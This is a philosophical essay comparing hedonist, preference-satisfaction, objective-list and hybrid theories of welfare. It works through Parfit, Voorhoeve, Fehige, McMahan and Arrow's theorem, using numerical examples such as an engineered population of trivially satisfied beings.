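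The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would want to say. That seems too harsh. Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, raise a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. When two lives are the same except that one has an extra good with no downside, people's judgements about that good may be unreliable. Someone who was 99% sure that hedonism is true would still choose reality for Boris, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's survey is therefore good evidence that people don't treat reality as worthless, but poor evidence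 of how much they value it.

The 2018 results are harder to interpret. Far more people accepted the machine when their family and friends had already gone, so some of the apparent preference for reality may be attachment to particular people. That wouldn't help hedonists much, since a hedonist has no reason to prefer real friends to equally enjoyable simulated ones. But a world without one's family is also less pleasant, so a hedonist would expect people to leave it.

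*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that trained philosophers were no better than other people at following the story. They gave inconsistent answers to different versions of it and misread it about as often.

The surveys cast doubt on the claim, made in many textbooks, that the experience machine alone refutes hedonism. They don't support hedonism either. In the one survey that held pleasure equal, nearly everyone treated something other than pleasure as good for Boris. A hedonist can still say these respondents were mistaken, since a survey of what people value can't settle what is good for them.

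### Preference satisfaction

Preference theorists can explain why the machine would be bad for someone who wants to write a real poem, since inside it she would only believe that she had written one. They can also respect the many ways people choose to live, because they don't need to decide whether chess or gardening is the better pastime. But in *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions the common assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. Some people want to plug in, and a preference theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them.

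We can't measure how well a life goes by counting satisfied wants. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of a person who wants a good job very much and a new bicycle a little. Getting either one satisfies one want, but the job does more for her. Using the percentage of her wants that are satisfied has the same fault. The simplest remedy is to look at her whole ranking of outcomes, so that one outcome is better for her than another if and only if she prefers it, all things considered.

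Another remedy is to score each satisfied want positively and each frustrated want negatively, according to its strength, and add up the scores. Parfit calls this the summative version. He rejects it by comparing fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. Each day of the endless life satisfies a few small wants, so its total eventually exceeds that of the fifty years, but he thinks it would still be the worse life. He makes a similar objection using the example of an addictive drug that gives its user a strong new want every morning.

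Parfit prefers a global version, which counts only what a person wants for her life as a whole or a large part of it. This gives the right answer for anyone who would choose the fifty years. But under this version, a man who wants a distinguished career above all, and has one, may count as doing well even if he dreads every working day. A mouse or a newborn baby presumably has no preferences about its life as a whole, so a strictly global theory implies that it has no welfare.

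### Which preferences should count?

Both versions need revising, because people want things for bad reasons and want things that have nothing to do with their own lives. The easiest cases involve factual mistakes. Greaves and Lederman imagine Ahmed, who wants to stay at home as long as he can and still catch the 7pm train. He prefers to leave at 6 because he wrongly believes that 6:30 would be too late. Leaving at 6 isn't better for him, so preference theorists look at what he would prefer if he knew the facts.

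This raises almost no problem in Ahmed's case, because the better-informed Ahmed has the same aims. The problem is greater when new knowledge would change what someone cares about. Suppose a contented nun would want a quite different life if she vividly knew what every other life was like. Some theorists correct only a person's factual beliefs and keep her fundamental values fixed, so they count the nun as doing well. Others let her values change too, and then she may be doing badly by the standard of someone she would hardly recognise. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, accepts that there is no single right way to idealise preferences and that different ways can give very different results. Whoever picks the method therefore helps decide what is good for the nun, which is awkward for a theory that was meant to leave this to her.

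Inconsistent preferences raise a similar difficulty. Someone might prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. She can't be better off with each than with the next all the way round, so theorists appeal to what she would prefer if she were rational. But we can remove the inconsistency by dropping any one of her three preferences:

| Preference we drop | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
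| Ice cream over pie | Pie, cake, ice cream |
| Pie over cake | Cake, ice cream, pie |
| Cake over ice cream | Ice cream, pie, cake |

Each dessert comes top in one of the repaired rankings. Rationality requires her to give up something but doesn't determine what. A theorist could say that ice cream is the most worthwhile, but Greaves and Lederman point out that if we build such judgements into "rational", we are relying on some other account of welfare.

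Parfit describes a case in which I meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and I strongly want him to recover. We never meet again, and when he recovers years later, I never hear of it. If satisfying any of my preferences benefits me, his recovery makes my life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, as most people do.

One repair is to count a preference only if the person believes she has got what she wanted. This handles the case of the stranger, but it makes welfare depend on the person's state of mind. If her belief must also be true, the machine is still bad for her, but real successes she never learns about do her no good. For example, a woman whose life's work succeeded would gain nothing from it if the letter telling her so were lost.

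Parfit instead considers counting only preferences about one's own life, which he calls the Success Theory. On this theory, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit me, because it isn't part of my life. Parfit argues that I can't turn my hope into a preference about my own life just by describing it as a want to live the life of someone whose hopes for strangers come true. He compares this to cutting his cheek while shaving. It becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but that isn't a real change in Confucius.

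The line remains hard to draw. Parfit imagines an exile who will never hear from his children again. On the Success Theory, he is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them. But he is worse off if one of them can't find work because of the education the exile chose for them, since he wanted to be a successful parent and failed. The distinction is understandable, but it is strange that the unemployment makes his life worse and the death does not, when he cares far more about whether his children live than whether they have jobs, and will never learn of either event.

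The same reasoning applies after death. Suppose the exile dies the day before his daughter has a breakdown that his mistakes caused. Parfit argues that if the breakdown would have been bad for him while he was alive and unaware of it, it is also bad for him when he is dead, since his death only ensures that he never finds out. Denying this would make the quality of his life depend on whether he died just before the breakdown or just after it.

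But accepting it means that a life can turn out better or worse long after it is over. If a woman plants a forest and her life's aim is for it to stand for a thousand years, a fire in the nine hundredth year means that she had a worse life. This is not a contradiction, because an outcome is a whole history and her lifetime welfare can depend on any part of it. But it does mean that the welfare of everyone who has ever lived may depend on what people do in the distant future. We could count only preferences that a person still has when those preferences are satisfied or frustrated, but then we would also ignore a fire that came a week after her death.

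These repairs do not rule out a strange preference held by someone who is well informed, consistent and thinking about his own life. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, and he still prefers counting grass. A preference theorist can say that counting grass is best for him. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, considered defining a person's good as what he would want if he foresaw all the consequences, but rejected this definition and added that the person's desires must be in harmony with reason. This requirement excludes counting grass, but only because Sidgwick thought some things are worth wanting and others are not.

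A more worrying case is someone who wants to suffer. Tomasik imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured. It doesn't enjoy the torture, but its desire grows stronger as the torture goes on. On a simple preference theory, torturing the pig is good for it. Tomasik suggests we should also count the parts of the pig's brain that register the agony, even though they don't control what it does. That gives a better answer, but it brings back much of hedonism. It also gives outsiders a reason to overrule a being's considered choices, which Tomasik finds troubling.

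If someone wants to be badly off, and not just to suffer, the theory can contradict itself. Suppose Victor feels so guilty that he wants his life to go badly. Suppose also that each satisfied want adds its strength to his total, each frustrated want subtracts it, and his life goes badly if the total is below zero. His other wants add up to 5, and his want to be badly off has a strength of 10. If that want is satisfied, his total is 15, so his life is going well and the want isn't satisfied after all. If it is frustrated, his total is −5, so his life is going badly and the want is satisfied.

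The contradiction disappears if Victor's other wants add up to 30, because his life then goes well, at 20, and he doesn't get his wish to be badly off. To avoid the contradiction in every case, we can leave out wants about how well one's own life goes. There is some reason to do this, since it is odd to count a want about the total as part of the total. Harsanyi had a similar reason for leaving out ethical preferences. But leaving out these wants also excludes the ordinary wish to have a good life, and it means that Victor's strongest wish about himself doesn't affect how well his life goes.

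### Objective lists

On an objective list theory, Victor would be badly off if he lacked the things that make a life good, regardless of what he wanted. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or betrayed, losing one's liberty and enjoying cruelty. Most lists also count pleasure as good.

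An objective list theorist and a preference theorist may agree that deception is bad for someone and still disagree about why. The preference theorist thinks it is bad because she doesn't want to be deceived, while the objective list theorist thinks she doesn't want it because it is already bad for her. This lets the objective list theorist explain why someone who spends his life counting grass is wasting it, and what is missing from life in the experience machine, where nobody has real friends.

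The weak point of objective list theories is scoring, because a theorist has to decide how much each good is worth and the list doesn't include these weights. Suppose a sociable man scores 9 for friendship and 2 for knowledge, and a solitary scholar scores 3 and 9. If the goods have equal weight, the scholar's life is better by 12 to 11. If friendship counts double, the sociable man's life is better by 20 to 15. Critics also find the lists arbitrary and ask what the items have in common. Objective list theorists can reply that there may be several ways to benefit someone, and that hedonism is also a list, with pleasure as its only item.

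The most common complaint is that these theorists impose goods on people who don't want them. If the complaint is about forcing people, it is often easy to answer. Friendship might be worth 20 to a hermit who wants no friends, but if we dragged him to parties he might lose 15 in freedom and 10 in pleasure, so he would be worse off. Even if he gained overall, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to force him, just as it may be wrong for the police to punish an innocent man even when this would prevent riots that would be a worse outcome.

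However, the hermit has a complaint even if nobody forces him to do anything. Suppose he gains friends without losing any freedom, but feels nothing for them. The theory implies that his life has improved by 20. Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person must have some appeal to him, at least if he were rational and aware, and that an idea of his good without that appeal would be "intolerably alienated". That seems right about the hermit, and the objection is hard to answer by adjusting the weights.

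Hybrid theories say that a good life requires both worthwhile things and wanting or enjoying them. On the view Parfit sketches at the end of his essay, what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love or rational activity while strongly wanting just these things. He argues that hedonists often imagine a life of knowledge without enjoyment, see little value in it, and wrongly conclude that only the enjoyment mattered. This assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A hybrid theorist might instead multiply those values, so that a life scoring 8 for worthwhile activity and 0 for enjoying it would total 0 rather than 8.

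Multiplying is too strict as it stands, because it implies that a baby gains nothing from enjoying a warm bath. It works even less well for suffering, since a terrible headache is bad for a person even though it isn't about anything and frustrates no worthwhile project. The hybrid view is more convincing as an account of the best things in life than of everything that makes a life better or worse.

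### When the accounts come apart

The choice between theories of welfare doesn't make much difference to a doctor or a teacher today. A girl who recovers from malaria feels better, gets what she wants, and can go back to her friends and school, so she is better off under each theory. But Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that this overlap just happens to hold in our world, and could end once people can design minds.

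The designers could, for instance, give a being intense pleasure directly, without friends or achievements to cause it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. An objective list theorist may think such a future has lost almost everything of value. A hedonist may think the same of a future full of art, science and friendship, because the resources could have supported far more bliss.

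The goods are separated differently in Designed, where 100 billion beings have everything they want but almost none of the other goods. The people of Small are assumed to have plenty of all these goods, so they score 80 under every account. The figures for Designed are stipulated to fit its description.

| Account | Small, each life | Designed, each life | Small, total | Designed, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
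| Hedonism | 80 | 1 | 800 billion | 100 billion |
| Preference satisfaction | 80 | 90 | 800 billion | 9,000 billion |
| Objective list | 80 | 5 | 800 billion | 500 billion |
| Hybrid | 80 | 0 | 800 billion | 0 |

Designed is better than Small on preference satisfaction, both in total and per life, but worse in both ways on each of the other accounts. Every row compares the same two futures, and no rule that ranks futures only by total or average welfare can settle the disagreement between the accounts.

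The objective list result is sensitive to what the list includes. Designed has ten times as many beings as Small, so its total is higher whenever each of its lives is worth more than 8. If a theorist included getting what one wants on her list and gave it a value of 10, Designed would have the higher total but still by far the lower average.

The 90 is also open to dispute. It makes sense if we score lives by the share of wants that are satisfied, but that method does not distinguish the job from the bicycle. If we add up wants by their strength, a being with three faint wishes may score far below a person in Small who has hundreds of strong ones and satisfies most of them. The designers could avoid this by making the wants strong. What these beings would want if they knew about friendship and pleasure also depends on how their designers made them. They might long for both, or they might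 fully understand what they were missing and still want only what they have.

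## When the outcome shapes what beings want

The beings in Designed want only what they already have because someone made them that way. Schools, jobs and marriages also change what people want, though less drastically, so a choice between two lives is often also a choice between two sets of wants. We can't then find the better life by asking which would give a person more of what she wants, because the answer depends on which set of wants we use.

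In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, who has an artist's tastes and could go to art school or business school. At art school he would keep his tastes but struggle to make a living. Business school would turn him into a successful banker who loves competition and sees no value in art. Preference theories are usually repaired by counting only rational, well-informed preferences about one's own life. Paul's preferences meet these conditions throughout, so the repairs don't settle which life is better for him.

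We score the two lives by asking what gambles Paul would accept in their place. As an artist, he thinks the best life is that of a successful artist, which gets 1, and the worst is that of a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, which gets 0. Life as a struggling artist who loves art gets 0.8, if we suppose he is indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the banker's life only 0.3, but if he became a banker, he would give it 1. We assume that as a banker he would give the artist's life 0.2, though Voorhoeve's argument doesn't need a figure for this.

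| | Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | Successful banker with a banker's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by Paul with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Rated by Paul with a banker's tastes | 0.2 | 1 |

### Present wants and later wants

If we use the wants Paul has now, we read along the top row, and art school is better for him. This respects his wish to shape his own future. But suppose he drifts into banking anyway, as time passes and he makes new friends. If we stick to the wants he started with, we have to score his life at 0.3, even though he thinks it is the best he could have. We would also have to count turning him back into an artist as a benefit to him, although he would hate the idea.

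We could instead score each life by the wants Paul would have while living it. That gives 0.8 for art and 1 for banking, so business school is better. This rule never overrides a person's own view of how his life is going. But it gives no weight to Paul's present wish to go on caring about art, so helping him remain an artist would count for less than giving him tastes that are easier to satisfy. The rule also compares 0.8 on one scale with 1 on another, and the artist's 1 and the banker's 1 may not stand for equally good lives.

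Parfit considers a smaller choice of this kind. Someone can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and will never regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that they had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit suggests comparing how strong the two preferences would be. If the person would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, then reading gives them the better evening.

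On this test, banking is better for Paul, because the banker prefers his own life by 0.8 and the artist prefers his by only 0.5. But this result depends on how highly we assumed the banker rates the artist's life. If he rated it above 0.5, his preference would be the weaker one and art would be better for Paul. Oddly, this means a business school could become a better choice for Paul just by teaching its students to despise art.

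### Counting wants by how long they last

Perhaps we should count all the wants a person ever has, and give more weight to those he has for longer. Bostrom defends this in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* with an example in which Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and we paint a wall after they die. Alice wants the wall to be yellow throughout her life. Bob wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. They will never know which colour we choose, but Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that satisfying their wants matters anyway.

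If duration didn't matter, each colour would satisfy one want, so all three would be equally good. Bostrom objects that this is unfair to Alice. If Bob could have both blue and green, he would gain more than she could, just because he changed his mind. The problem is worse if his favourite colour drifts gradually from blue to green. He would then have infinitely many slightly different wants, which would outweigh those of a thousand people like Alice. Bostrom instead divides each life into minutes and gives every minute equal weight, so yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each.

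We can apply the same method to Paul. Suppose he had an artist's tastes for 30 years and has now had a banker's tastes for 10. If we weight each row of the table by the years he has spent with those tastes, the artist's life scores (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/40 = 0.65, and the banker's life scores (30 × 0.3 + 10 × 1)/40 = 0.475. By this measure, it would be better for him to become an artist again. Voorhoeve objects that, on a rule like this, evening classes in art appreciation would improve Paul's welfare even though he now sees no value in them. The banker's life scores higher once he has had a banker's tastes for about 19 years. It is hard to believe that what is good for Paul could change overnight because his years with a banker's tastes had passed a certain number.

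Bostrom considers a similar objection about a sailor, Simbad, who always wanted a burial at sea but decides in his last week that he would rather be buried beside his wife. Usually we can explain why the last wish should prevail. It may be better informed, or Simbad may have wanted a fitting end to his life all along and only recently realised what that was. Bostrom accepts that if no such explanation applies, someone who aims only to satisfy wants should bury him at sea.

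We could avoid this by counting only a person's most recent wants. Bostrom objects that this rule would let someone escape her obligations by travelling in a fast enough spaceship, because in special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened.

Bostrom measures duration by how much experience a person has, not by the clock. Otherwise a man who wanted to be king could strengthen his claim by sleeping dreamlessly for thousands of years. An upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, has a thousand times as much experience in an hour if she runs at a thousand times normal speed, so her wants get a thousand times as much weight. Whoever controlled the computers could then decide a conflict between two groups by speeding one of them up.

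### Wants about wants

Paul also has preferences about what to want, and Voorhoeve thinks these are central to most people's lives. Being devoted to a friend, for example, includes wanting to stay devoted to her. Someone who didn't care what he valued, or cared only about having preferences that were easy to satisfy, would have no real commitments. This is why each column of the table combines a job with the tastes that go with it.

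A stable want about wants can sometimes settle which option is better. Suppose a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by the time the day arrives she prefers steak. She still wants whichever dinner would give her more pleasure, so steak is better for her. Paul has no such stable want. As an artist he wants to keep loving art, but as a banker he is glad that he no longer does, so his wants about his wants conflict too.

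Voorhoeve concludes that no measure of preference satisfaction can fully respect people's views of their own good, because those views can change. He suggests judging welfare by goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, family life and success in one's main projects. His list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. This is close to an objective list theory. Such theories are usually criticised for overriding people's own views, but that criticism is weaker if preference theorists also have to override one of Paul's views.

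### Learning to want less

Paul's case assumes that nobody forced him into banking and that he didn't change his tastes because his circumstances were too limited. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people stop wanting things because they can't have them. Jon Elster began *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so on a simple preference theory he loses nothing by going without. Elster thought this was a serious problem for utilitarians, because the fact that people want nothing better doesn't show that an arrangement is good for them if they stopped wanting something better only because it was out of reach. He contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can get, as the Stoics recommended.

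Sen made a similar argument about poverty. A beggar or a landless labourer may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, since always longing for more would be unbearable. He may get most of what he has allowed himself to want and still be hungry. Sen therefore looks at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well and take part in community life.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly undernourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They were not angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. If we judge lives only by how well people's wants at the time are satisfied, the programme made these women worse off until their conditions improved, because it gave them wants that they couldn't yet satisfy. That seems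 wrong, because they were already badly off and the programme helped them to see it.

It is hard to say which adapted preferences we should discount. Nearly everyone adapts their wants to what is possible, often sensibly. A woman of forty who gives up her dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter and takes up gardening doesn't seem to have deformed preferences. Discounting only wants that result from threats or lies would miss the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, since nobody threatened him or lied to him. Asking what people would want if they were better informed may not help either, because someone can know exactly what clean water is like and still have trained herself not to long for it. The natural explanation of the difference is that clean water is worth having and most people can do without an Olympic medal. But this explanation relies on a view about which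 things are good for people, and preference theorists hoped to avoid relying on such a view.

### The addictive drug

In Parfit's example of the addictive drug, someone injects you, and you then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and your supply will never run out. You would prefer not to be an addict, but only mildly, since the main inconvenience is carrying the drug around.

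Suppose your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000, and your desire for an injection each morning has a strength of 10. If we add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, staying clean scores 1,000, while being an addict scores −1,000 plus 10 for each morning. By this count, you are better off as an addict after 201 mornings. After ten years, you have satisfied morning desires with a total strength of about 36,500. Parfit thinks it is clear that the injections have done you no good at all.

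Ignoring every want that a person would prefer not to have gives the wrong result for pain. Someone in severe pain strongly wants the pain to stop, but she would prefer not to have that want, because without it she wouldn't be in pain. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that her pain is not bad for her.

On Parfit's global view, which counts only preferences about life as a whole, the drug makes your life worse because you would refuse it beforehand and regret it afterwards. This verdict depends on your global preference being the same whether or not you take the drug. If a second ingredient made users glad to be addicts, your global preference would depend on whether you took the drug, and the same problem would arise as in Paul's case. Counting only global preferences prevents many small wants from outweighing a considered preference, but it doesn't help when the considered preference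 changes too.

### Creating a want in order to satisfy it

A simpler explanation of what is wrong with the drug is that nobody benefits when we create a want and then satisfy it. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a view of this kind, which he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied want is exactly as good as no want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

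In Fehige's best-known example, we give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House to be red, and we paint it red. Kate now has an extra, satisfied want, but we don't seem to have done her any good. If we had given her the pill and left the tree alone, the extra want would have been unsatisfied.

Antifrustrationism holds that having a satisfied want is exactly as good as having no want. Since a satisfied want is better than a frustrated one, on this view having no want is also better than having a frustrated one. A frustrated want therefore counts against an outcome in proportion to its strength, and a satisfied want adds nothing. Suppose someone's satisfied wants have a total strength of 85 and her frustrated wants have a total strength of 5. Her life scores 80 on the ordinary method, which subtracts the second total from the first, and −5 on antifrustrationism.

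Peter Singer reached a similar view while trying to explain why it is wrong to kill one person and replace her with another. McMahan (2025) describes the dispute in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* Singer held that killing a person is usually wrong because she wants to go on living. H. L. A. Hart asked why satisfying a new want couldn't make up for thwarting this one. If we kill a woman who strongly wants to live, then create someone with an equally strong want and satisfy it, the sum of satisfied wants needn't fall.

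Singer replied that creating a want is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. He called this the debit view. For instance, we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. On this view, the replacement's satisfied wants leave the ledger at zero, so they can't make up for frustrating the first woman's want to live.

### The world with no wants

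On antifrustrationism, a satisfied want is never better than no want, so no world can be better than one in which nobody wants anything. A lifeless galaxy would be exactly as good as a world in which everyone got everything they wanted, and better than a world in which one person had a single frustrated wish. If someone lived for a thousand wonderful years and had one wish that never came true, it would have been better, on this view, if she had never lived.

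Defenders can point out that this gives nobody a reason to wipe out the people who already exist, since most of them want very much to go on living. They can also question our reaction to the thousand wonderful years. We naturally imagine a life full of pleasure and friendship, and we may be responding to these. A thousand years of satisfied wants like Kate's want for a red tree, with no enjoyment, is less obviously better than nothing.

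That seems right, but not every defender can use it. In the preface to their collection *Preferences*, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that in essence "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences". If so, pleasure and friendship matter only because people want them. Creating someone who wants pleasure and giving her plenty of it would then do no more good than painting Kate's tree.

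McMahan's main objection is that, on the debit view, satisfying people's wants could never make their lives worth living. People begin life with no wants. If every new want puts them in debt, and satisfying it only brings them back to zero, then no amount of satisfaction can bring them above zero.

McMahan thinks Singer was misled by the example of thirst. Bernard Williams distinguished between conditional wants, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, and categorical wants, which give us a reason to stay alive. A want for water is usually conditional, while a want to finish a novel or see one's children grow up can be categorical. McMahan agrees that satisfying a conditional want only prevents something bad, but thinks that acquiring and satisfying a categorical want makes a life better.

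An antifrustrationist might reply that a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting. Once a woman exists and wants to finish her novel, her death would frustrate that want. But McMahan points out that people constantly satisfy their old categorical wants and need new ones for their lives to go on being good. Singer could say that the new wants are useful because they help satisfy a broader want people already have, such as wanting a good life. McMahan answers that this broader want would then have no content, because on the debit view a good life can consist only of satisfying wants one already has. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks welfare is nothing but preference satisfaction.

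Singer avoided the problem by adding a second kind of value. He thought that pleasure, love and knowledge are good whether or not anyone wants them, so creating people can be good even though satisfying their wants adds nothing. McMahan argues that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose a child's life would contain goods worth 80 and frustrated wants with a strength of 5. Creating the child is an improvement only if the goods can outweigh the frustration, for a net gain of 75. But if they can, 14 such children would bring a net gain of 1,050, which would outweigh one person's want to live even if it had a strength of 1,000. People would still be replaceable, though not one for one. Singer could say that no amount of pleasure or love ever outweighs a frustrated want, but then it would be wrong to have any child who would ever be disappointed.

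If we only want to rank outcomes, the more damaging side of the dilemma is the conclusion that almost nobody should have children. On the other side, someone can accept that 14 good lives make a better outcome than one and still deny that anyone may kill to bring it about. McMahan himself thinks moral constraints on killing are the best way to show that people aren't replaceable. But such a constraint doesn't remove the conclusion about having children, because that follows from the ranking itself. So Singer does better to let pleasure and love outweigh frustrated wants.

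McMahan also considers a compromise, on which new satisfied wants are good for people who will exist whatever we do, but are never a reason to create anyone. Parents would then have a reason to encourage a love of music in their daughter, but her future love of music would be no reason to have her. But if we treat frustrated wants the same way, even strong ones are no reason to avoid creating someone who would never get anything she wanted. We could avoid this result by counting the wants of created beings only when those wants go unsatisfied, or by appealing to another kind of value, such as the badness of suffering.

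### Has Designed passed the test?

Designed scores very differently under these views. Suppose each person in Small has satisfied wants with a total strength of 85 and frustrated wants with a total strength of 5, which gives the 80 we assumed. The beings in Designed have no frustrated wants. For Singer's view, we can use the hedonist's figures, 80 units of pleasure for each life in Small and 1 for each life in Designed, as the value that doesn't depend on wants.

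| View | Small | Designed | No beings at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied wants are good | 800 billion | 9,000 billion | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | −50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Debit view, with pleasure added | 750 billion | 100 billion | 0 |

If satisfied wants are good in themselves, Designed is far better than Small. Under antifrustrationism, Designed is neutral but still better than Small, because people in Small are sometimes disappointed. Small is better only if pleasure can outweigh frustration. If no amount of pleasure can do so, Designed is best, an empty future is second, and Small is last.

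The beings in Designed are new and have never had any other wants, so nobody has changed their wants to make them easier to satisfy. This differs from a plan to alter the people of Small until they wanted only what they had. Those people don't want to be changed in this way, so the plan would frustrate a want, which gives even an antifrustrationist a reason to object. The beings in Designed also haven't learned to settle for less, as Sen's labourer did through hunger. If asked, they would say they were glad to have the wants they have, provided their designers had built in that attitude.

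The better objection is that the test has become too easy. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that wants of this sort are a problem for desire theories of welfare in general. If every satisfied want is good for a being, a being is better off for wanting two and two to make four. Its designers could improve its welfare further by strengthening that want, or by adding a want for the sun to be hot, without changing anything else about its life. A preference theorist can accept this and ask what these beings could be missing if they want nothing more. But it is hard to see why anyone should want to create them for their own sake.

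McMahan's argument gives us reason to think that it is good to have and satisfy some new wants, but we don't have to treat all new wants alike. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness, and thinks that striving for what we want, as well as getting it, is often good for us. The beings in Designed never have to strive for anything. Their score might also be lower on Bostrom's view. He leans towards counting wants only while a being is conscious of them, and beings that have never lacked anything may seldom think about what they want. Either point would let someone deny that Designed is excellent without concluding that an empty galaxy would be just as good. But that person would then be judging these lives partly by what the beings experience or do, and not only by whether they get what they want.

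## Putting different beings on one scale

Comparing the total welfare of Small and Designed assumes that a unit of welfare means the same in a person's life as in an engineered being's. If welfare depends on preferences, it isn't obvious what could make this true. Suppose Ann prefers outcome X to Y, while Bob prefers Y to X. If we move from X to Y, Ann loses and Bob gains, but their rankings don't show whether his gain is larger than her loss.

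We can learn more by asking each of them about gambles, as we did with Paul's choice of career. Suppose their answers lead us to score X, Y and Z at 100, 60 and 0 for Ann, and at 0, 8 and 10 for Bob. The scores add up to 100 for X, 68 for Y and 10 for Z, so X looks best. But 0, 80 and 100 would fit Bob's answers just as well, because multiplying all his scores by 10 doesn't change which gambles he would accept. The totals are then 100, 140 and 100, and Y looks best. Gambles let us compare Bob's gains with one another, but not with Ann's.

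Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison between people. In a level comparison, we judge that one person is better off than another. In a unit comparison, we judge that one person gains more from a change than another person gains or loses. Maximizing the total requires unit comparisons, while helping the worst-off person requires level comparisons to identify that person.

### Arrow's theorem

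Perhaps we could combine people's rankings directly, without comparisons between people. Majority voting is the obvious way, but it can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with only three people. If they rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might meet:

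1. It works for every combination of rankings that people could have.
2. It always ranks the options, perhaps with ties, and never produces a circle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
4. Nobody is a dictator, a person whose preferences the result always follows whatever anyone else wants.
5. Its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

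Arrow's theorem is that if a group has more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The fifth condition excludes many ways of estimating how strongly people prefer something. For example, with four options, the Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on. If one voter ranks the options ABCD and two others rank them BACD, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The Borda count treats the distance between two options in a ranking as a sign of strength, but that distance depends on what else is on the list.

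The theorem shows that we can't always find the better outcome for a group from rankings while keeping all five conditions, though one outcome may still be better than another. Sen later showed that giving each person a cardinal scale doesn't help if we can't compare the scales. Even if we have numbers for Ann and Bob, we face the same impossibility unless we know how her units relate to his.

Asking people to grade options instead of ranking them avoids Arrow's impossibility only if people mean the same thing by "good" and "acceptable", so we must already be able to compare one person's "good" with another's. We could then call an option better if its middle grade is higher, and this rule meets versions of all five conditions. But if people may have very different standards for awarding grades, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result much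 like Arrow's applies.

### Are comparisons meaningless?

Arrow didn't think we could add comparisons between people's utilities to his framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that people can't look into each other's minds to measure satisfaction, so nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

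In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) retold a story about a high-caste Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think science could settle their disagreement. He was happy for people to count everyone as equally capable of happiness, provided they admitted that this was a value judgement. He therefore thought the dispute made very little practical difference.

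Robbins was right that we can't measure happiness as we measure height, but that doesn't make every comparison only a value judgement. We can't observe other people's pain directly, yet we often know that they are in pain. If their behaviour, their circumstances and the similarity of their brains to ours are good evidence of this, they can also be good evidence that one person is in more pain than another.

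Some comparisons of welfare between people are hard to deny. As Greaves and Lederman point out, most of us are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and a donor who pays $5 for a child's mosquito net loses much less than the child can expect to gain. Economists have tried to avoid such judgements by approving a change if the winners could compensate the losers with money. But this in effect assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a billionaire as to a beggar, which is itself an implausible comparison between people.

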